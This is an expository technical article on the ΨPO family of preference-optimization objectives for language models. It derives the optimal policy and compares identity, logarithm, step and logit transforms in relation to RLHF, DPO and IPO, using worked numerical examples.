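# Transformations of preference probability in the ΨPO family of objectives

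## The ΨPO objective and its ingredients

ΨPO, short for Ψ-preference optimization, is a family of objectives for training language models on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Every member rewards a response according to how likely people are to prefer it to an alternative, and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The members differ only in the function Ψ, which converts that probability into a reward. Under an assumption about human preferences, one choice of Ψ reproduces two standard training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Choosing a Ψ that leaves the probability unchanged gives identity preference optimization (IPO).

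### Preference probabilities and hard labels

Suppose a user asks a model why the sky is blue. Response A explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B takes four paragraphs and includes an equation. If 80% of a large pool of raters pick A, the preference probability of A over B, written p(A ≻ B), is 0.8. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced ΨPO, defines this quantity as the probability that a randomly chosen person, shown the prompt and both responses, chooses the first. p(B ≻ A) is therefore 0.2, and a response compared with itself has a preference probability of 1/2.

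The preference probability measures the share of people who prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. A value of 0.8 could come from a pool in which four fifths find A marginally clearer and the rest strongly dislike it. Some labeling interfaces also record strength. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training.

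Nobody observes the 0.8 directly, either. A preference dataset typically lists a prompt, two responses and a hard label, which is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues treat this label as the toss of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p. A single rater produces a 1 or a 0, and neither is close to 0.8. Even with three raters, all three choose A with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, so the data would show a unanimous win for A slightly more than half the time, although a fifth of people prefer the other response.

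### Win rate and logit

The win rate of a response is its average preference probability against opponents drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, µ. If µ picks A and B equally often, A is compared with itself half the time and with B the other half. Since A is preferred to B with probability 0.8, its win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the win rate of B is 0.35. If µ instead picks B nine times in ten, the win rate of A rises to 0.77, even though the preference probabilities are unchanged.

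A policy is a language model described by the probability that it produces each response to a given prompt. Its win rate is the average win rate of the responses it produces. If µ is again split evenly, a policy that answers A 90% of the time and B otherwise has a win rate of 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62.

The logit, or log-odds, maps a probability p to an unbounded scale by logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.39 at 0.8 and about −1.39 at 0.2. It is about 4.60 at 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

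### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Preference training starts from a model that already writes competent answers, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good ones. This starting model is the reference policy, πref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from it. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ πref) = the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

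If πref gives A and B 50% each and training moves π to 90% on A, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Dropping B altogether raises it to log 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum in this example. Now suppose πref produces some response once in a thousand tries, and π produces it half the time while keeping the other responses in their old proportions. The divergence is then about 2.8. A KL penalty is thus fairly small for dropping responses and much larger for making improbable ones common.

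### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters compare pairs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response on its own. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out, every competitor has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

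p(y ≻ y′) = γ(y) / (γ(y) + γ(y′)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

Here r = log γ is the score of a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, the inverse of the logit. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score has no effect.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds p/(1−p) of y against y′ are γ(y)/γ(y′), so multiplying the odds along a chain of responses cancels the strengths in the middle. If p(C ≻ D) = 0.6 and p(D ≻ E) = 0.7 for three responses C, D and E, the odds are 1.5 and about 2.33. Their product is 3.5, so p(C ≻ E) must be 3.5/4.5, or about 0.778. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use these figures to show that the model requires more than a consistent ordering. If raters instead preferred C to E with probability 0.7 or 0.9, they would still rank C above D above E, but the model would be false.

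Because the model is rigid, it needs very few parameters. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, and nine free scores determine them all. This helps when labels are scarce, but it also means the model cannot represent many patterns of preference. The clearest example is a cycle, in which C beats D, D beats E and E beats C.

### RLHF and DPO

RLHF in its standard form fits scores first and trains the policy afterwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure. Raters compare pairs of responses from the fine-tuned starting model. Developers then train a reward model r(x, y), typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for prompt x and response y, by minimizing the average of

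−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood: a score gap of 1 amounts to a predicted preference probability of 0.73. In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref).

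E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and τ, the regularization strength, sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from πref. Rafailov and colleagues, who write β for τ, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters saw, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

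DPO dispenses with the separate reward model and with generating responses during training. It fits the policy to the recorded comparisons by minimizing the average of

−log σ( τ log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − τ log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] ).

This is the reward-model loss with τ log(π/πref) in place of the score. At the start of training, π equals πref, so both terms are zero and the implied preference probability is 1/2 for every pair. Training widens the gap between the two terms, and τ determines how much the policy must change to reach a given preference probability. With τ = 0.1, an implied preference of 0.8 requires the probability of A relative to B to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so across 200 tokens a factor of a million comes to about 7% per token. Rafailov and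 colleagues showed that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy.

### The objective

Azar and colleagues proposed to maximize, over policies π,

E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x)) ] − τ KL(π ‖ πref), with x from ρ, y from π and y′ from µ.

The prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution ρ. The policy being trained, π, generates y, which is compared with a response y′ drawn from µ, so π affects only one of the two responses. Here p is the true preference probability over the whole population of raters, and the formula does not use scores. Ψ can be any nondecreasing function from probabilities to real numbers. The KL term and its weight τ, which must be positive, are the same as in RLHF.

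Since µ is fixed, each response y has a single transformed win rate, the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ drawn from µ. This average acts as the reward of y in ΨPO, and the optimal policy has a closed form in terms of it. When Ψ(p) = p, the transformed win rate is the ordinary win rate.

Ψ is applied to each probability before averaging, so the choice of Ψ can change which response is best, even with the same raters and opponents. Suppose µ offers two opponents equally often. Response F beats them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.65, and response G with 0.9 and 0.3. F has the higher win rate, 0.625 against 0.6, but G has the higher average logit, 0.67 against 0.51. Such a reversal cannot happen if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because a response with a higher score then does better against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath state the general result that, under Bradley–Terry and with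 no KL penalty, all strictly increasing transforms share the same optimum.

With the penalty, the choice of Ψ affects the optimal policy even when everyone agrees on the best response. The table uses the sky example again, with µ and πref each assigning probability 1/2 to A and B, and τ = 0.1.

| Probability of A under π | Win rate of π | Average logit of π | KL from πref | Objective, Ψ = identity | Objective, Ψ = logit |
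|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.583 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.581 | 0.624 |

Of these three policies, the one that still answers B a tenth of the time scores highest under the identity, and the one that never answers B scores highest under the logit. Part of this difference arises because the logit is at least four times as steep as the identity everywhere, so the same τ restrains it less. Comparing two transforms at equal τ can therefore mislead. The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the curve, and adjusting τ cannot remove it.

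### Why Azar and colleagues introduced it

The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023, when DPO was new, and at the AISTATS conference in 2024. Azar and colleagues observed that RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model fitted to collected data to judge the different responses that the policy produces later. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first. Azar and colleagues wanted an objective expressed only in preferences, so that they could ask what RLHF and DPO maximize in those terms.

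RLHF and DPO optimize the average logit of the preference probability, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) repeats this condition, without which choosing the logit does not turn ΨPO into DPO. The logit is statistically convenient, but choosing it is also a decision about values, because Ψ determines how much an additional percentage point of agreement among raters counts at each level of agreement. Azar and colleagues argued that the logit gives too much weight to near-certain preferences and so invites overfitting. As a remedy, they proposed IPO, which uses Ψ(p) = p and a squared loss on the labels. Lambert's textbook assigns the logit to IPO, but the original paper assigns it to RLHF and DPO.

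Another argument for the general form doesn't depend on either method. Zhang and Ranganath asked which ways of evaluating a model respect preference data, and imposed two conditions. For a single prompt, response and opponent, the evaluation must increase with the preference probability. For mixtures of prompts, responses or opponents, it must be the corresponding weighted average of the individual evaluations. Only averages of a strictly increasing function of the preference probability meet both conditions. This is the first term of ΨPO with flat stretches of Ψ ruled out. The proof supports putting Ψ inside the average, but gives no reason to prefer one strictly increasing Ψ to another.

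### What a user of the family has to choose

Training with ΨPO requires four choices, which interact. For example, multiplying Ψ and τ by the same positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a value of τ means little unless Ψ is also specified.

The dataset often determines the comparison distribution µ. In the textbook setup, both responses in a pair come from the starting model, so µ and πref are the same. In practice, the responses may come from other models. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, pair chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Because the two responses in each pair come from different models, no single µ describes both.

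Because the preference probability p is unknown, some methods estimate it first. One can fit Bradley–Terry scores, or train a model to predict p for any pair and average its output over opponents. Zhang and Ranganath also mention training a model to predict the transformed win rate directly. DPO and IPO skip this step and fit the policy to the labels.

Ψ is the subject from here on. The other three choices come in where they change what a given Ψ does.

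## Deriving the optimal policy for a chosen Ψ

For a given Ψ, µ, πref and τ, a few lines of algebra give the policy that maximizes the ΨPO objective. The probability of each response under that policy is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its transformed win rate divided by τ. This formula can be used to work out what a given transform rewards and whether two transforms can rank the same responses differently.

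### The closed form

Assume that π can be any probability distribution over a finite set of responses. The policy's behavior on one prompt then places no limits on its behavior on another, so the derivation can take one prompt at a time. Write g(y) for the transformed win rate of y, which stays fixed during training because µ does. Assume for now that it is finite. The objective is then

Σ π(y) g(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/πref(y)],

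where both sums run over all responses. Dividing by τ, which is positive, does not move the maximum. Since g(y)/τ is the logarithm of exp(g(y)/τ), the two sums merge into one:

Σ π(y) log[ πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y) ].

The numerator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Let Z be their actual sum, Σ πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ), and define

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z.

Replacing the numerator by Z π*(y) turns the expression into

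log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique maximizer. Azar and colleagues give this argument in an appendix, and Zhang and Ranganath derive the same policy by rewriting the objective as a divergence to minimize. The last line also shows that a suboptimal policy's objective falls short of the maximum, τ log Z, by exactly τ KL(π ‖ π*).

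In the sky example, with µ and πref split evenly and τ = 0.1, the win rates of A and B are 0.65 and 0.35. When Ψ is the identity, the optimal odds of A over B are exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the best policy answers A 95.3% of the time. Its objective value is 0.586, slightly above the 0.583 of the policy that answers A 90% of the time. When Ψ is the logit, the average log-odds are 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B, and the optimal odds of A over B rise to about a million to one.

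For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [πref(y)/πref(y′)] × exp((g(y) − g(y′))/τ).

The reference policy enters the odds between two responses only as a multiplier. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks responses by how much training raises their probability relative to πref, and "ranking" has that meaning here. When πref is lopsided, the better response can still be unlikely. If πref produces the better response, A, only 1% of the time, a twentyfold increase in its odds raises its probability to only 17%. A response that πref never produces stays at zero, whatever its win rate. Any other response keeps some probability as long as g is finite, but g may be infinite if Ψ is unbounded and a preference is certain.

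The exponential comes from the KL penalty, not from Ψ, so changing the penalty changes the optimal policy even when Ψ stays the same. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows any Bregman divergence as the penalty, including KL and squared Euclidean distance. With half the squared Euclidean distance, each response's optimal probability would be its reference probability plus (g(y) − λ)/τ, or zero if that sum is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities total 1.

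Computing π* directly is infeasible for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^900 responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, and they designed DPO around the ratio formula, which does not contain Z.

### Shifting and scaling Ψ

Adding a constant C to Ψ adds C to every g(y). Each term πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) is then multiplied by exp(C/τ), and so is Z, so π* does not change. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, observe the same invariance in a version of the problem where the opponent also adapts. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues prove for rewards in general. It may also depend on the opponent's response y′, because adding c(y′) to Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) changes every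 g(y) by the same amount, the average of c over µ.

Multiplying Ψ by a positive constant k has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing τ by k, because both change the exponent from g(y)/τ to k g(y)/τ.

Comparing transforms therefore requires a common scale for τ. One reasonable convention is to set τ in proportion to each transform's slope at p = 1/2, which is 1 for the identity, 2 for the logarithm and 4 for the logit. A τ of 0.1 for the identity then corresponds to 0.2 for the logarithm and 0.4 for the logit. With these settings, the three transforms give similar policies when raters are almost evenly split, but the policies differ more as preferences become more lopsided.

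### Why the logit recovers RLHF and DPO

With Ψ(p) = logit(p), g(y) is the average log-odds of y against its opponents. Nothing so far has required any assumption about the preference probabilities. Now suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) for some scores r. The logit undoes the sigmoid, and

g(y) = average over y′ of [r(y) − r(y′)] = r(y) − (average of r over µ).

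The last term is the same for every y, so it drops out of the optimum:

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z′,

with Z′ again the constant that makes the total 1. RLHF maximizes the average of r minus τ times the same KL divergence. The derivation above, with r in place of g, gives it the same optimal policy, provided the reward model has learned the true scores.

For DPO, take logarithms in the ratio formula and rearrange:

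r(y) − r(y′) = τ log[π*(y)/πref(y)] − τ log[π*(y′)/πref(y′)].

DPO passes the right-hand side through a sigmoid to get the preference probability that a policy implies. For π*, this probability equals the true one for every pair. The expected logistic loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so π* minimizes the expected DPO loss.

The proof uses the Bradley–Terry assumption only once, to replace logit p(y ≻ y′) with r(y) − r(y′). For the earlier responses C, D and E, with p(C ≻ D) = 0.6, p(D ≻ E) = 0.7, p(C ≻ E) = 0.778 and µ drawing each response a third of the time, the average logits are 0.553, 0.147 and −0.700. C leads D by 0.405, which is the logit of 0.6, consistent with the proof. If p(C ≻ E) rises to 0.9 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the average logit of C rises to 0.868 while that of D is unchanged, so the lead grows to 0.720.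 The optimal policy then separates C and D as if 67% of raters preferred C, although the actual share is still 60%.

Under Bradley–Terry, the comparison distribution µ affects only the constant, so the logit gives the same optimum for any µ. Otherwise, the optimum can depend on µ. In the altered example, the lead of C over D is 0.405 if µ always draws D and 1.35 if it always draws E. ΨPO with the logit is still well defined here, but RLHF and DPO follow the Bradley–Terry fit, which in general does not reproduce the average logits.

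### What the other transforms reward

When Ψ is the identity, g(y) is the win rate. A one-point increase in the probability that y beats an opponent counts the same whether it is from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%, and a gain against one opponent offsets an equal loss against another that is equally likely to be sampled. Voting theorists call this quantity the Borda score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a normalized version as the number of comparisons a response wins divided by the number it takes part in. With enough labels, this fraction approaches the response's average chance of beating a sampled alternative.

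When Ψ(p) = log p, exp(g(y)) is the geometric mean of the preference probabilities of y, so the optimal policy multiplies πref(y) by that mean raised to the power 1/τ. One very low probability lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, so the logarithm favors responses that do tolerably well against all the responses they are compared with.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reached the logarithm by a different argument. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to one chosen reference response, and they want to sample from πref conditional on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, the target is proportional to πref(y) p(y ≻ yref), which is the ΨPO optimum for Ψ = log, τ = 1 and a µ that always draws yref. Other values of τ raise the probability to the power 1/τ. In practice, they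 take a fitted Bradley–Terry reward, subtract the reward of the reference response and apply log σ.

The practitioner chooses the reference response in this method, as they choose µ in ΨPO. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on a canned refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of the answers' rewards as the reference reward.

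Let Ψ be a step function equal to 0 below 1/2, 1/2 at exactly 1/2, and 1 above 1/2. Then g(y) is the share of opponents that y beats by a majority, with ties counted as half, and a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. If µ is uniform, ranking by g is the same as ranking by the Copeland score, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the number of rivals a candidate beats by majority.

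Such coarse scores often tie. The survey describes a voting rule by Ge and colleagues that breaks Copeland ties by comparing margins of victory. ΨPO with a step function has no tie-break, so responses with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as under πref.

The table shows the results of all four transforms for C, D and E with their original probabilities, which follow the Bradley–Terry model. µ and πref are uniform over the three responses, and τ is 0.1.

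| Ψ | g(C), g(D), g(E) | Optimal probability of C | of D | of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.626, 0.533, 0.341 | 68.8% | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| Logarithm | −0.485, −0.655, −1.134 | 84.5% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| Step at 1/2 | 0.833, 0.500, 0.167 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Logit | 0.553, 0.147, −0.700 | 98.3% | 1.7% | under 0.001% |

The logit looks much sharper than the identity in the table mostly because the two functions differ in scale. With the matched values of τ, 0.2 for the logarithm and 0.4 for the logit, C gets 68% and 71%, close to the identity's 69%. Zhang and Ranganath also found that the logit gave a sharper target than the identity, in an illustration that used equal regularization for both.

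### When every Ψ gives the same ranking

If y is at least as likely as y′ to be preferred over each opponent, applying a nondecreasing Ψ to these probabilities preserves the ordering, and so does averaging over opponents with any weights. Hence g(y) ≥ g(y′) for every nondecreasing Ψ and every µ, and training multiplies the probability of y under πref by at least as large a factor as that of y′.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher score has a higher preference probability against every opponent, because the sigmoid is increasing. The rows are therefore always ordered, and the choice of Ψ changes how far the policy moves but cannot reverse the order of two responses, as the table illustrates.

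This argument does not require the sigmoid. Zhou and colleagues derive a broader class of choice models in which p(y ≻ y′) = F(u(y) − u(y′)) for some strictly increasing function F, and the rows line up there for the same reason. Thurstone's model, for example, uses the cumulative normal curve as F. The link between the logit and RLHF does depend on the sigmoid, because for another F, the transform that recovers the scores u is the inverse of F.

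Chen and colleagues assume only strong transitivity, a still weaker condition. It requires that the responses have an order in which, whenever i comes before j and j before k, raters prefer i to k at least as strongly as they prefer i to j or j to k. Under this condition, Chen and colleagues prove that the identity preserves the order for any µ. Their proof uses the row-by-row inequality, so the conclusion extends to every other nondecreasing Ψ.

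The shared optimum that Zhang and Ranganath found under Bradley–Terry applies to the objective without the KL penalty, so Ψ can still matter when the penalty is included. Without the penalty, the optimal policies are those that produce only responses with the highest score. The regularized optimum approaches that set as τ goes to 0, but at any positive τ the transforms generally give different probabilities. A transform with flat stretches can also give the same reward to responses with different scores. For example, if µ contains only weak opponents that C and D each beat with probability above 1/2, the step transform gives C and D the same reward.

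The opponents also influence the size of the move, except under the logit. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry scores 3, 2 and 0. If µ always draws the response with score 2, the first two responses have win rates of 0.73 and 0.50, and at τ = 0.1 the identity multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 10. If µ always draws the response with score 0, their win rates are 0.95 and 0.88, and the identity only doubles the odds. The logit multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000, in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under the identity, shifting µ toward strong opponents widens the gap between two responses when one's advantage over the other is concentrated on strong opponents.

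### When the rows cross

Let µ draw two opponents with equal probability. Response y beats the first with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.45, while response y′ beats each with probability 0.72. Neither response does better against both opponents, and which one ranks higher depends on Ψ.

| Ψ | g(y) | g(y′) | Favored response | Weight on the first opponent above which y is favored |
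|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.70 | 0.72 | y′ | 0.54 |
| Logarithm | −0.42 | −0.33 | y′ | 0.63 |
| Step at 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | y′ | never |
| Logit | 1.37 | 0.94 | y | 0.36 |

The logit of 0.95 is 2.94, which more than offsets y's logit of −0.20 against the second opponent. If πref produces both responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the identity makes y′ about 1.2 times as likely as y, and the logit makes y about 72 times as likely as y′. Raising τ moves both ratios toward 1 but never past it, so the two transforms favor different responses at every τ. These preferences violate Bradley–Terry, which requires the difference between the logits of y and y′ to be the same against both opponents. Here y leads y′ by 2.00 against the first opponent and trails by 1.15 against the second.

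The last column of the table gives the weight µ must put on the first opponent for each transform to switch to y. For the identity, this weight is 54%, so a modest change in the mix of opponents can matter as much as the choice of Ψ.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the two opponents. One response beats the reference response with probability 0.9 on both qualities. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Summing the logits gives an exact tie, while summing the logarithms favors the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1, which is preferable if a response has to be good on both qualities.

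Different choices of Ψ can agree on which of two responses is better even when their rows cross. With two equally likely opponents, a response that scores 0.9 and 0.3 does at least as well under every nondecreasing Ψ as one that scores 0.2 and 0.8, because the average does not depend on which opponent gave which score. For a fixed µ, every nondecreasing Ψ ranks y at least as high as y′ exactly when y has first-order stochastic dominance over y′. This means that, for every threshold t, the total weight of the opponents that y beats with probability t or more is at least the total for y′. If y's total is lower at some t, a step function at t favors y′.

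The best-known example of a supposed reversal does not follow from the closed form. Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on a preference grid with four responses. At τ = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival with probability 0.99 and loses to the other two, while IPO chose one that beats all three rivals, each with probability 0.75. They attribute the difference to the 0.99. But with a uniform µ, the average logit is 0.60 for DPO's choice and 0.82 for IPO's, so the logit and the identity both rank IPO's choice higher, and averaging logits did not cause the difference in their training runs.

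A response that a majority prefers to every other may not rank first. Suppose H beats both J and K with probability 0.51, and J beats K with probability 0.99. With a uniform µ, the win rate of H is 0.51 and that of J is 0.66, so the identity ranks J first even though a majority prefers H to J. The logarithm and the logit do the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the identity, for any µ fixed in advance there are preferences under which some response beats every other by a majority and still fails to come first. They also show that a µ chosen to suit the preferences can put the majority winner first. In this example, µ would have to draw H more than 96% of the time, with J and K sharing the rest equally.

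The step at 1/2 does not have this problem. As long as µ gives every response some weight, a response that beats all others always ranks first, because it loses credit only for the comparison with itself, while any rival also loses the winner's full weight. But the step ignores how far each preference probability is from 1/2 and registers only which side it falls on. If two raters in a hundred switched from H to J, H would drop from 0.51 to 0.49 against J, and J would take first place.

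## Measuring sensitivity to near-certain preferences

When one more rater in a hundred prefers a response, its reward rises by an amount that depends on the slope of Ψ at the preference probability p. The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1−p)), which is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The identity has a slope of 1 everywhere. The slope of the logarithm is 1/p, so it is large only when a response almost always loses.

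| p | Slope of identity | Slope of logarithm | Slope of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

Raising a preference probability by one percentage point, from 0.98 to 0.99, increases its logit by 0.70, about as much as raising it by 17 points, from 0.50 to 0.67. Azar and colleagues suggest that this may be undesirable. Both changes roughly double the odds, and going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of raters who disagree. Whether that should count as much as the change from 0.50 to 0.67 depends on what those raters object to.

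The slope affects the policy through both responses in a pair. If p(y ≻ y′) rises by a small amount δ, then p(y′ ≻ y) falls by δ, and the log-odds of y over y′ in the optimal policy rise by about

[µ(y′) Ψ′(p) + µ(y) Ψ′(1−p)] × δ/τ.

The second term matters for the logarithm, whose slope is only about 1 at p = 0.99 but 100 at 0.01, the losing response's preference probability. If µ draws both responses, the logarithm is therefore sensitive to near-certain preferences too. It is insensitive to them only when µ rarely or never draws the winner, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, where the opponent is always one chosen reference response. In that case, a response's reward can exceed the reference response's by at most log 2, about 0.69.

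### Two responses and a matched τ

Suppose there are only two responses, y and y′, that µ and πref each give them probability 1/2, and that p is the probability that raters prefer y. Each response faces itself half the time, which contributes the same amount to both rewards. The difference in transformed win rates is logit(p) for the logit and p − 1/2 for the identity, so the optimal policies are

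logit: π(y) = σ(logit(p)/τ)

identity: π(y) = σ((p − 1/2)/τ).

At τ = 1 the logit policy produces y exactly as often as raters prefer it.

| p | Logit, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 59.9% | 83.2% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 62.0% | 87.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% | 88.1% |

In the τ = 1 columns, the identity barely moves the policy at p = 0.6, and even when raters are unanimous, the policy still gives the losing response 38% of the time. The identity's weak effect at this τ is therefore not limited to near-certain preferences. Most of the gap between the two transforms disappears in the last column, where τ is chosen to match their slopes at p = 1/2. They then agree almost exactly at p = 0.6 and differ by 7 points at p = 0.9.

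For a single pair with p below 1, some τ makes the identity reproduce the logit policy exactly. The choice of Ψ matters because the same τ applies to every prompt. Suppose p is 0.6 on one prompt and 0.99 on another. The logit at τ = 1 gives the better response 60% and 99% of the time. To reach 99% on the second prompt, the identity needs τ of about 0.107, and it then gives the better response 72% of the time on the first. When τ is set so that the identity matches the logit on settled questions, the identity moves the policy further on contested ones. If τ is instead set to match the slopes at p = 1/2, the identity moves the policy as far as the logit does on contested questions and less far on settled ones.

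The table's logit column also applies to the logarithm. With two responses and an even µ, the logarithm's difference in transformed win rates is half the logit's, so at a matched τ of 1/2 the values are identical.

### When the penalty stops working

Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain, and that with the logit it has no effect at p = 1. The log-odds are then infinite, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of τ. With the identity, τ still has an effect, since the optimal policy produces the winning response with probability σ(0.5/τ), which falls toward 1/2 as τ grows.

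Regularization fails completely only when p is exactly 1. For p below 1, the logit policy has odds of (p/(1−p))^(1/τ), and a large τ still limits those odds. At τ = 10, the policy produces the better response 61% of the time when p = 0.99 and 72% when p = 0.9999, but 100% when p = 1.

Preferences shared by everyone are rare, so the argument depends on estimates of p. Azar and colleagues point out that a few labels can easily make an uncertain preference look certain. If the true preference is 0.8, even ten raters will all choose the better response about 11% of the time, and a single label always gives an observed share of 0 or 1. If that share is used as p in the logit, the optimal policy gives zero probability to a response that only one rater rejected.

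In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset with two responses and one label for each prompt, which they say describes some public preference datasets. They show that the minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on πref at any positive regularization strength, while IPO can still move between πref and the preferred response as τ changes. Azar and colleagues found the same contrast in small training runs with three responses.

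These results assume a policy that can fit each prompt separately. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so a label that favors the longer answer on one prompt can offset a label that favors the shorter answer on another. If the model cannot distinguish the two cases, its implied preference may end up near the overall share of 0.8, even though every label is 1 or 0. The more capacity the model has to memorize individual pairs, and the more often it trains on them, the closer it comes to the case Azar and colleagues describe.

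### Reward models as a safeguard

Standard RLHF fits scores to the same labels with the same logistic loss as DPO, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to underfitting of the reward model. With unanimous labels, the best-fitting score gaps are infinite, but training never reaches them, and developers usually regularize the reward model as well. The gaps therefore stay moderate, and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation, as their experiments compare only DPO and IPO.

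An appendix to the paper proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy even without the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite set of scores fits the data best. When labels are unanimous, no finite set does. Both methods then move toward the same extreme, and they differ only in how far training takes them. A separate reward model therefore protects the policy only to the extent that it is underfitted.

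Later work supports the mechanism but not the idea that RLHF is safe. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) restores the missing reward model and trains the policy to reproduce its rewards. The training targets are therefore the reward model's finite score gaps instead of raw labels. With a sufficiently diverse set of unlabeled examples, this training is equivalent to optimizing the usual RLHF objective. The paper acknowledges that the method needs a reliable reward model, which must be trained on the same noisy preferences.

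Reward models can overfit too. To address this in RLHF, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes training the reward model on the current labels in each epoch, then using its predictions to help update those labels, so that hard labels gradually become soft. Rewards still change substantially for frequently compared responses but little for rarely compared ones. This method would be unnecessary if ordinary training reliably left reward models underfitted.

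In one direct comparison, RLHF did worse than DPO when the preference labels were noisy. For *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Both methods reached a mean reward of 0.99 on clean labels. When 40% of the labels were reversed at random, DPO ended at 0.88 and RLHF at 0.78, so the reward model gave no visible protection. Reversing labels also makes them less one-sided, however, so this tests robustness to noise more than the effect of unanimous preferences.

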